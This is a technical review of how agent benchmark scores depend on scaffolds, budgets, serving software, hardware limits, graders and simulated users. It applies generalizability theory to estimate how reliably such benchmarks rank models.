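He also reports that the effect of context is smaller than 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex, which seems inconsistent with such low power. He got these limits by resampling the observed tasks. Most of those tasks are at the floor or the ceiling and show no difference between the arms, so the average difference stays close to zero when they are resampled. But resampling can't produce a kind of task that the sample lacks. If a context file supplies a crucial fact on one task in ten, a random sample of 15 tasks will contain no such task 21% of the time. Khatri acknowledges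 that the limits are descriptive and that the experiment was too small to establish that context has no effect.

### An untested explanation of the earlier conflict

Khatri proposes that the earlier studies disagreed because their tasks were informative for different agents. He didn't test this hypothesis, and he notes that he would need the exact tasks from both studies to do so. The hypothesis also fits this disagreement poorly, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success. Floors and ceilings in pass rates can hide an effect on success, but time and cost can rise or fall even on a task that an agent always solves.

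His suggestion that the savings in Lulla and colleagues' experiment come from the mechanics of longer prompts doesn't work either. A longer prompt might explain higher costs, but not shorter runs with fewer output tokens.

One of Khatri's smaller results suggests a different explanation. The context file for the compiler project opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file, it did so 2.4 times, and its average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Codex's running time didn't change, and on another repository, whose tests are fast, Claude took longer with context. The opshin result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it while looking through the data afterwards. If it holds up, a context file saves time when it curbs a time-consuming habit of the particular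 agent, and adds time when it contains instructions for extra work. Both earlier studies could then be right about cost, even with the same agent, because their repositories had different files.

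## Scaffolds, budgets and software that make scores non-comparable

Some published tables openly compare models tested under different settings. For SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 and three other models running in the Claude Code scaffold with models running in OpenHands. A 3-point gap between models from different groups could come from the models or the scaffolds.

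### Scaffolds

In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests from a customer played by another language model. The benchmark comes with four scaffolds: one uses the model provider's tool-call interface, one adds worked examples, one has the model write only its next action, and one has it write out its reasoning first. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o once in each scaffold on 15 tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's success rate by up to 0.267, or 4 of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet when the models wrote only actions, and came last when they also wrote out their reasoning.

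The test was too small to establish any of this. A net difference of 4 tasks is the strongest evidence when the two scaffolds disagree on only those 4 tasks, and even then the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. No single contrast was significant. Some of the 0.267 difference is also probably luck, because it is the largest of 18 possible contrasts.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also calculate that the scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in results and the model for only 0.8%. They ask readers to treat this only as an ordering, but even the ordering is doubtful. If $k$ options are equally good, chance alone gives them an average share of

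$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

of the variation in $N$ independent results. With 180 results, that is 1.7% for four scaffolds and 1.1% for three models.

In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable server. The original scaffold fetched every page, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the file by itself. With this scaffold, a script without any language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. The benchmark's developers then handed those jobs to the model and tested seven models on a task with duplicate records. All seven had submitted identical files in the original scaffold. After the change, four still submitted perfect data, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. A scaffold that does this much may be good product design, but it hides the differences between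 models.

The largest of these tests is by Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, research and software tasks, with partial credit for each part of the work. Here are the average scores of four of the models:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
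| Codex | 69.8 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

Scores under the best and worst scaffolds differ by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen. The difference can be larger when only tasks with full marks count. GLM-5.3 earned full marks on 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, a difference of 37 tasks.

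Each combination ran only once, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as GLM-5.3's. On 20% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got full marks in either Codex or OpenCode but not in both. If GLM-5.3's results differed at the same rate, its gap would be about five standard errors.

A scaffold can suit a model poorly if it lacks a tool the model tries to use. Goose has no separate tool for reading text files, so the model has to use shell commands. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. OpenCode has the tool Qwen tried to call, and other models in Goose switched to the shell. The failed calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of Qwen's low score. In some other runs, Qwen kept reconsidering its plan without writing it down or carrying it out.

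The scaffold doesn't always matter this much. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that one model scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's own scaffold, 74.2% in SWE-agent and 72.0% in Claude Code. With 500 tasks, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Holding a scaffold fixed means fixing its version and settings as well as its name. Yao and colleagues recorded each scaffold's release and limited every run to 150 turns and the same context length. If a study of tools runs both arms in the same scaffold, the gain it measures is valid for that scaffold. But GPT-5's baseline scores differed widely across WALT, SkillWeaver and Hybrid-Agent, so the gain could differ in other scaffolds.

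### Budgets

Hajimiri and colleagues compared adding components to a web agent with giving a plain agent more steps. They tested three components that learn from earlier tasks. Agent Workflow Memory writes down procedures, Agent Skill Induction turns them into functions, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. Agents with these components had ten steps per task, while the plain agent had 15 and also used *pruning*, a simple rule that removes duplicated text from each page.

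Zhang points out in his review that this plain agent differs from a standard one in two ways, its steps and its pruning. The results for individual sites make it possible to separate them. These are the averages for Gemini 3 Flash over 655 WebArena tasks:

| Agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| Plain, 10 steps, pruned | 42.6% | 63,900 |
| Plain, 15 steps | 45.4% | 82,700 |
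| Plain, 15 steps, pruned | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| Agent Skill Induction, 10 steps | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3% | 82,600 |

Without pruning, the plain 15-step agent still beat all three alternatives, while using about as many tokens as ReasoningBank and fewer than the other two.

With this model, the three components gave no average gain even at an equal number of steps. They helped on individual sites, but those gains disappeared when the plain agent got more steps. For example, Agent Skill Induction led by 4 points on the shop administration pages at equal steps but trailed by 4.4 when the plain agent had more. The pruned 15-step agent also had the highest average with the two other models tested, leading by 3.7 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.0 with Qwen 3.6-27B, though the smaller lead could be due to chance.

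A step limit controls token use only roughly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the 15-step agent used slightly more tokens than two of its competitors. Evaluators also need to count the tokens of the whole system, because a component can add many tokens without making many model calls of its own. On the shop, Agent Workflow Memory used about 6,000 tokens per task for its own calls, but the saved procedures it added to the agent's prompts brought them to 64,000 tokens, compared with 45,000 for the plain 15-step agent.

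Tools built in advance, such as SkillWeaver's and WALT's, need different accounting because the tokens used to build them are spread over every later use. If a library takes 10 million tokens to build and saves 10,000 per task, it breaks even after 1,000 tasks. In a 200-task evaluation, counting all the tokens used to build it would make it look wasteful, and counting none would make it look more efficient than it is.

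Agents given the same limits may also differ in how well they can use them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that giving web-search agents more tool calls didn't by itself improve their results. The extra calls helped once the agents could see how many they had left. A scaffold that displays the remaining budget therefore has an advantage under the same limit.

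### One agent or several

In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model divide up a task or check each other's work. A team often makes many more model calls than a single agent, so a better score may only reflect the extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and maximum number of total iterations, so each team member got fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

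Under these conditions, the value of a team depended on the task:

| Benchmark | Relative change with a team, from the worst kind of team to the best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, team members could search news and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left less of its fixed budget for crafting.

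Kim and colleagues contrast this with earlier claims that adding agents generally helps. It is unclear how much of the change comes from matching the budgets, because earlier studies mostly used tasks without an environment to interact with, such as short programming problems. Voting corrects errors more easily on such problems.

They also propose a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression in which adding agents has a small positive effect that shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The two effects cancel out at

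$$P^* = -\frac{\beta_\text{agents}}{\beta_\text{interaction}} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} = 0.17$$

This value is on a standardised scale and corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The evidence for the rule is weak. The interaction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for related configurations. In a check on software repair and command-line tasks, the rule predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks.

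In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer-service tasks. They gave each team a shared limit on the tokens it could write in a conversation, based on how many the single agent used. They didn't count the tokens the models read, because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. Under a limit on total tokens, the team would have used up its allowance mostly by reading the same instructions several times.

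The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and subject area, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This is good evidence against that particular team but weaker evidence against teams in general. The member that planned the work couldn't see the tool descriptions, and another member, when ordered to change data, failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run the full experiment with it.

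### Serving software

A model that runs on a researcher's own computer needs serving software. This software inserts the tool descriptions into the prompt, then converts the model's text back into tool calls. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to four popular packages:

| Software | What happened by default |
|---|---|
| Ollama | Accepted requests for Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, refused them for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 |
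| llama.cpp | Ran all four, including the models that Ollama refused |
| vLLM | Refused the request for both models tried |
| SGLang | Accepted the request but returned the tool call as ordinary text |

A scaffold can easily turn a refused request into a score of zero. The one in this study retried the request, gave up and saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. An analyst who counted valid tool calls would have reported 0% for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, although neither model had run.

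Tang and Zheng then measured how often a model's turns contained a valid tool call. They supplied the tools through the software's dedicated field, through that field plus written instructions, or through written instructions alone:

| Model | Field only | Field and instructions | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59% | 89% | 91% |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | Not possible | 38% |
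| Gemma-3-4B | Refused | Not possible | 100% |

An evaluator who wants to treat all four models identically has to use written instructions, the only method that works for all of them. But written instructions seem to put Llama at a disadvantage, because its training included the dedicated format. These averages come from only eight runs, though, and on a set of simple programming problems Llama made valid calls every time with instructions alone. A model can also make valid calls without finishing the task. Gemma-3-4B often made one correct call and then stopped responding.

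To avoid such errors, an evaluator can send every model a test call before the experiment, record the software version and log rejected requests separately from the model's failures. Tang and Zheng used Ollama 0.30.8, and a later release may reject requests to different models.

### Machines and time limits

Coding agents install software, compile programs and sometimes train small models, so their scores can depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on such command-line work. Scores differed by 6 percentage points, or about five of the 89 tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01).

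*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 points across models after removing the limits on memory and time. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as building the game Doom for an unusual processor. Agents repeatedly ran out of time on these tasks under the limits but solved them reliably without them. If five tasks go from certain failure to certain success, the score rises by 5.6 points.

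Running many tasks on one machine can leave an agent less time to work, because the tasks share the network connection and downloads take longer. Two laboratories that set the same time limit can therefore give their agents different amounts of working time.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 addresses this by calibrating its limits. It ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they needed, then set limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the length limit. The calibration has to be repeated as agents change, since an agent that tries longer computations may run into limits that didn't affect earlier agents.

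### Tasks, graders and simulated users

Leaving out part of a benchmark can change an agent's score considerably. Hajimiri and colleagues left out WebArena's map site because it was unreliable. Their pruned 15-step agent solved 44.8% of the tasks on the other four sites. If they had also left out GitLab, where the agent solved only 29.1% of tasks, its score from the same runs would have been 50.7%.

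Corrections to a benchmark can change scores just as much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). A score of 60% on the repaired version may therefore be no better than 50% on the original. Later versions also contain different tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks, 20 of them revised, down from 74 in version 3.0.

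Graders can differ in what they check. ComtradeBench's original grader checked the format of the submitted file, the agent's own record count and its log, but never compared the data with the correct records, so invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested τ-bench's grader the same way, it rejected wrong answers because it checks the final state of the database. Testing a grader with correct, empty and invented answers before an experiment takes little work and reveals such faults.

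When a language model plays the customer in a benchmark, the choice of that model can change the agent's score. Yang and Shi cite a test in which one agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the customer model changed. An agent has an easier job if the customer gives the order number and explains the problem without being asked. The choice also affected Yang and Shi's own comparison of single agents and teams. In one combination, the team tied with the single agent when GPT-5.2 played the customer, but led by 10 points with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default. With only 50 tasks, some of that difference may be chance. Using the same customer model throughout makes the results comparable, and repeating part of the experiment with a second customer model shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

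Demonstrations that overlap with the test can raise an agent's score without making it better at new tasks. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the test tasks, and a fifth of the test tasks also appear in the demonstrations used to build its tools. If the agent with these tools solves 90% of that fifth and still solves 40% of the rest, its score rises by 10 points.

Removing identical tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, because WebArena's tasks come from templates. If researchers split the tasks at random into two halves, a template with four tasks has an 87.5% chance of appearing in both. A tool built to fork one repository would then be tested on forking another. Researchers can prevent this by keeping each template's tasks in the same half, much as Yao and colleagues did with tasks that shared a grading template. Agents also shouldn't be able to look up the answers. For SWE-bench Pro, the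 Sage developers deleted each project's history after the task's starting point, since it could reveal the correct repair.

### A standard framework or whole systems

Zhu and colleagues compare the single standard framework they want for testing models to a wind tunnel. Engineers comparing two wings test both at the same air speed and density, rather than on different aircraft in different weather, so that only the wing changes. The tunnel doesn't reproduce a real flight, but it shows what the wing contributes. Similarly, testers of graphics processors keep the rest of the computer the same and don't compare scores obtained with different drivers.

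Zhu and colleagues argue that commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex are poorly suited to comparing models. Developers tune these products for their own models, so a test would partly measure how well a competitor's model copes with software made for another. Zhu and colleagues want a neutral scaffold that is revised through public discussion and released in numbered versions, with no comparison of scores across versions. The standard would apply only to tests of models, so companies could still design their products as they like.

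The strongest objection is that identical treatment can still favour some models. Wings are designed for different speeds, and a tunnel that runs at only one speed favours the wings that suit it. Yao and colleagues measure how well a model $m$ suits a scaffold $h$ by comparing its score with what the two averages would predict:

$$I_{mh} = \bar{Q}_{mh} - \bar{Q}_m - \bar{Q}_h + \bar{Q}$$

$\bar{Q}_{mh}$ is the score of the combination, $\bar{Q}_m$ the model's average over all scaffolds, $\bar{Q}_h$ the scaffold's average over all models, and $\bar{Q}$ the overall average. Kimi-K3 averages 66.0, Claude Code averages 65.9 and the overall average is 65.0, so the prediction for Kimi in Claude Code is 66.9. The combination scored 60.0, about 7 points less. Even a neutral scaffold has to use some format for tool calls, and Llama-3.2's results suggest that the choice of format alone can favour one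 model over another. A permanent standard scaffold would also give developers a reason to train their models for it.

The other objection is that people use whole systems. A company choosing a coding agent can't buy a model's ability separately from the software that runs it. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent software. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, concludes that scores describe the model together with its framework, tools and budget. On WebArena-Pro, the best commercial combinations solved about twice as many tasks as the best model did in the generic agent, so a ranking of models in the generic agent would be of little use to someone choosing between products.

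To measure how much a shared scaffold lowers models' scores, Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds using some of their tasks and tested the choices on the rest. Choosing the best scaffold for each model, rather than one for all ten models, raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The average score hardly changed. A well-chosen common scaffold is therefore a reasonable compromise for most of these models, but it can still put a particular model at an unfair disadvantage.

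Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how the choice of comparison can change the answer:

| Comparison | Kimi-K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Claude Code | 60.0 | 68.7 | −8.7 |
| Both in OpenCode | 69.5 | 69.0 | +0.5 |
| Average over all seven scaffolds | 66.0 | 67.1 | −1.1 |
| Each in its best scaffold | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 |

Each row is a legitimate comparison. DeepSeek would look much better than the other model if Claude Code were the standard scaffold, and the two would look equal if OpenCode were. A result from one scaffold therefore supports a claim only about that scaffold. Testing every model in the same few scaffolds would support a broader claim but cost more. The last row is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but the best of seven single runs is partly luck, so the scaffold should be chosen on separate tasks.

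Comparisons of whole systems also need a common budget. Even with the same limit of 150 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.95 per task in Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw. It earned full marks on 24.8% of the tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw.

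## How far a model ranking carries over to other scaffolds and tasks

Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score almost the same with the OpenCode scaffold, but DeepSeek leads by 8.7 points with Claude Code. Educational testing has a similar problem, because a student's essay mark depends on the topic and on who marks it. *Generalizability theory*, a statistical method developed for such tests, can estimate how well a ranking of models would carry over to other scaffolds, tasks and benchmarks.

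### From essay marks to agent scores

Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In an earlier paper, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam had worked out the case where scores vary with two aspects of the measuring procedure, such as the topic and the marker. Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error, $X = T + E$. Generalizability theory splits the error by its source, which NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, writes as

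$$X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \cdots$$

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) explains the method with an imaginary writing test. The tester first decides which topics and markers would be acceptable. The ones used are a sample from this *universe*, and a student's *universe score* is their average score across the whole universe. In a *G study*, several people mark essays on several topics, and the tester estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A *D study* then uses these estimates to compare plans, such as adding a topic or a marker.

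Comparing agents is like marking essays, with models as the students, tasks as the topics, and scaffolds as the markers. A marker who is equally harsh on everyone doesn't change the ranking, but one who favors long sentences can. Likewise, a scaffold that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't affect their order. Only an interaction between model and scaffold can change it, as when Claude Code suits DeepSeek better than Kimi.

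### Results from a few fixed examples

Psychologists call a related problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which Herbert Clark criticised in 1973. Suppose that people in an experiment read ten nouns faster than ten verbs. Testing another thousand people would make the result for these twenty words very precise, but it wouldn't show whether people generally read nouns faster than verbs.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests that ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) made the same criticism of brain imaging, where conclusions strictly apply only to the pictures or words used. Yarkoni argued in 2022 that the criticism also applies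 to other things researchers hold fixed, such as the experimental task and the research site.

An agent study with hundreds of tasks and one tool library has the same weakness, and using three libraries helps only a little. Lou and colleagues tested five models on WebArena. The average gain across the models was 1.8 points with WALT's tools, −0.3 with SkillWeaver's and 15.3 with Hybrid-Agent's, for an overall average of 5.6 points. If the errors of the 15 gains are independent, the overall average has a standard error of only about half a point as an estimate for these three libraries in their own frameworks.

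The overall average is far less certain as an estimate for all the libraries someone might build. The three library averages have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, which gives a standard error of $8.5/\sqrt{3} = 4.9$. With only three libraries, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, from −15 to +27 points. Even this interval is rough, because the libraries were not chosen at random. The study is therefore very weak evidence about the average effect of tools.

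### The reliability of a model ranking

For a benchmark where every model attempts the same $n_T$ tasks in the same $n_S$ scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_T\, n_S}}$$

- $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance of the models' universe scores, meaning how much the models really differ on average over all tasks and scaffolds.
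- $\sigma^2_{MT}$ measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them. It shrinks as tasks are added.
- $\sigma^2_{MS}$ measures how much models differ in which scaffolds suit them. Only more scaffolds reduce its effect.
- $\sigma^2_{res}$ covers everything else, including the luck of a single run.

The overall difficulty of a task and the overall quality of a scaffold don't appear, because they affect every model equally.

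Suppose that the variances, in log-odds, are 0.6 for models, 1.0 for models and tasks, 0.3 for models and scaffolds, and 3.3 for the rest. An evaluator can afford 400 runs per model:

| Plan | Reliability | Reliability with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 400 tasks | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2 scaffolds, 200 tasks | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 4 scaffolds, 100 tasks | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 8 scaffolds, 50 tasks | 0.90 | 0.94 |

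With 400 tasks in a single scaffold, the errors that depend on tasks are nearly zero, but the scaffold term is still 0.3. Adding more tasks therefore can't raise the reliability above $0.6/(0.6+0.3)$, or 0.67. Spreading the same number of runs over eight scaffolds raises it to 0.90.

Reliability is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the universe scores. If both follow bell curves, the chance that an evaluation puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

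$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R}}{\pi}$$

A reliability of 0.67 means getting 80% of pairs right, and 0.90 means 90%. Guessing would get 50%.

### Estimates from agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a group at Princeton University maintains. The HAL data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, where a model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The other 13 benchmarks belong to the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks.

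Rankings of model-scaffold combinations are more reliable than rankings of models. On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability is 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. By the formula above, a ranking would put two combinations in the right order 92% to 98% of the time, but two models only 63% to 87% of the time. If a scaffold suits one model especially well, that advantage is real for people who will use the two together, but it adds error to a ranking of models. Differences between good and bad scaffolds also spread out the combinations' scores, which makes the combinations easier to rank.

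| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for models | With unlimited tasks | With unlimited tasks and four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.97 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.95 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.90 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.89 |
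| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.83 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.71 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.66 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.52 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.42 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. The two benchmarks with about 300 tasks each are among the four least reliable for ranking models, so having many tasks does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

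Hardy and colleagues describe the limit from adding tasks as applying under the observed scaffold coverage, which is two or three scaffolds per benchmark. But their published variances reproduce these reliabilities only if each model runs in one scaffold. The results therefore describe a typical single-scaffold test, and averaging over the available scaffolds would do better. The last column extends their estimates to four. If $c$ is the ceiling with one scaffold, the ceiling with $k$ scaffolds is

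$$c_k = \frac{k\,c}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

Even four scaffolds would leave the ranking on Online-Mind2Web poor.

They also estimated *inter-scaffold reliability*, the expected correlation between models' scores in two scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. A team that tests web agents in one scaffold may therefore learn little about which model would do best in another.

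A scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score much, so two scaffolds with the same score could suit different tasks. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the choice of scaffold than on the choice of model.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A benchmark, too, is a sample from the tests someone could have used. If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of agent work, the error in the ranking becomes

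$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MB}}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MBS}}{n_B n_S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_B n_T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{res}}{n_B n_T n_S}$$

where $n_B$ is the number of benchmarks and $n_T$ is now the number of tasks in each. $\sigma^2_{MB}$ measures how much models differ in which benchmarks suit them, and $\sigma^2_{MBS}$ how much a scaffold's fit with a model changes from one benchmark to another.

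Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates imply variances of 0.61 for models, 0.27 for models and benchmarks, 0.13 for models and scaffolds, 0.30 for the three together, 0.77 for models and tasks, and 3.29 for the rest. With 270 runs per model, those variances give:

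| Plan | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 270 tasks, 1 scaffold | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 90 tasks, 3 scaffolds | 0.58 |
| 9 benchmarks, 30 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 0.74 |
| 9 benchmarks, 10 tasks each, 3 scaffolds | 0.85 |

Adding benchmarks helps more than adding scaffolds, and adding both helps most. This comparison doesn't count the work of connecting each scaffold to each benchmark, which can be considerable.

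These numbers apply only to claims about agent work in general. Someone who wants an agent for shopping websites gains nothing from a programming contest benchmark and would do better to sample several web benchmarks.

Spreading tasks out can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced design would be about as reliable for $19,000. The design with their largest projected saving, 83%, uses about 14 tasks per benchmark and costs $8,144, but its reliability is only about 0.71. Small samples are also less dependable for identifying the top model. When Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the full one, but about one draw in six put a different model first.

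The estimates of model strength were checked against four other benchmarks. Their average rank agreement with those benchmarks (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four differences in agreement between the two methods was clearly larger than chance would produce.

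### How certain the estimates are

Each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the model rankings from its two scaffolds could be almost unrelated or fairly similar.

Many combinations of model and scaffold are also missing. USACO has 13 models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two did. One or two models provide little evidence of how much scaffolds change a ranking, so the estimates for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions, which allow for large interactions between model and scaffold.

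The scaffolds may differ more from each other than the ones a buyer would choose between. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and model rankings might be more similar across two commercial coding agents. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues cite a finding that the worked examples in one τ-bench scaffold overlap with the airline test, so some of the differences in results between scaffolds on that benchmark could come from leaked answers.

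Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because similar models are harder to tell apart. In the invented example with one scaffold and 400 tasks, replacing the models with a more similar group, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.6, would lower the reliability from 0.66 to 0.24, even though the benchmark would be no worse.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. Even for the five models with results for every combination, the estimated reliability of an overall safety score was very uncertain, at 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was projected to raise the reliability only to 0.51. Most of that improvement would come from the extra benchmarks, because most of the error came from models doing well on different benchmarks. Five models are too few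 to estimate how much models in general differ.

### Stable rankings under a change of scaffold

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that rankings remain stable when the scaffold changes, although absolute scores don't. The study covers seven HAL benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues also used, plus Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds.

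Ndzomga aimed to rank agents using fewer tasks by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails contribute little to a ranking. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode had too few, with only four.

To test a change of scaffold, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using the agents from every scaffold but one. Ndzomga then ranked the agents from the remaining scaffold twice, by their scores on the chosen tasks and by their scores on the whole benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 on Terminal-Bench and 0.90 to 0.96 on the HAL benchmarks where the test was possible. Predictions of the full scores were much worse, accounting for an average of 65% of the variation between agents even with the best selection method for each benchmark.

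Both rankings in this test come from the same scaffold, so if that scaffold favours DeepSeek over Kimi, it does so on both the chosen tasks and the whole benchmark. Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another, while model B solves 50% in both. A well-chosen half of the tasks could reproduce all four scores exactly. Ndzomga's test would then show perfect agreement within each scaffold, even though the order of the models reverses between scaffolds.

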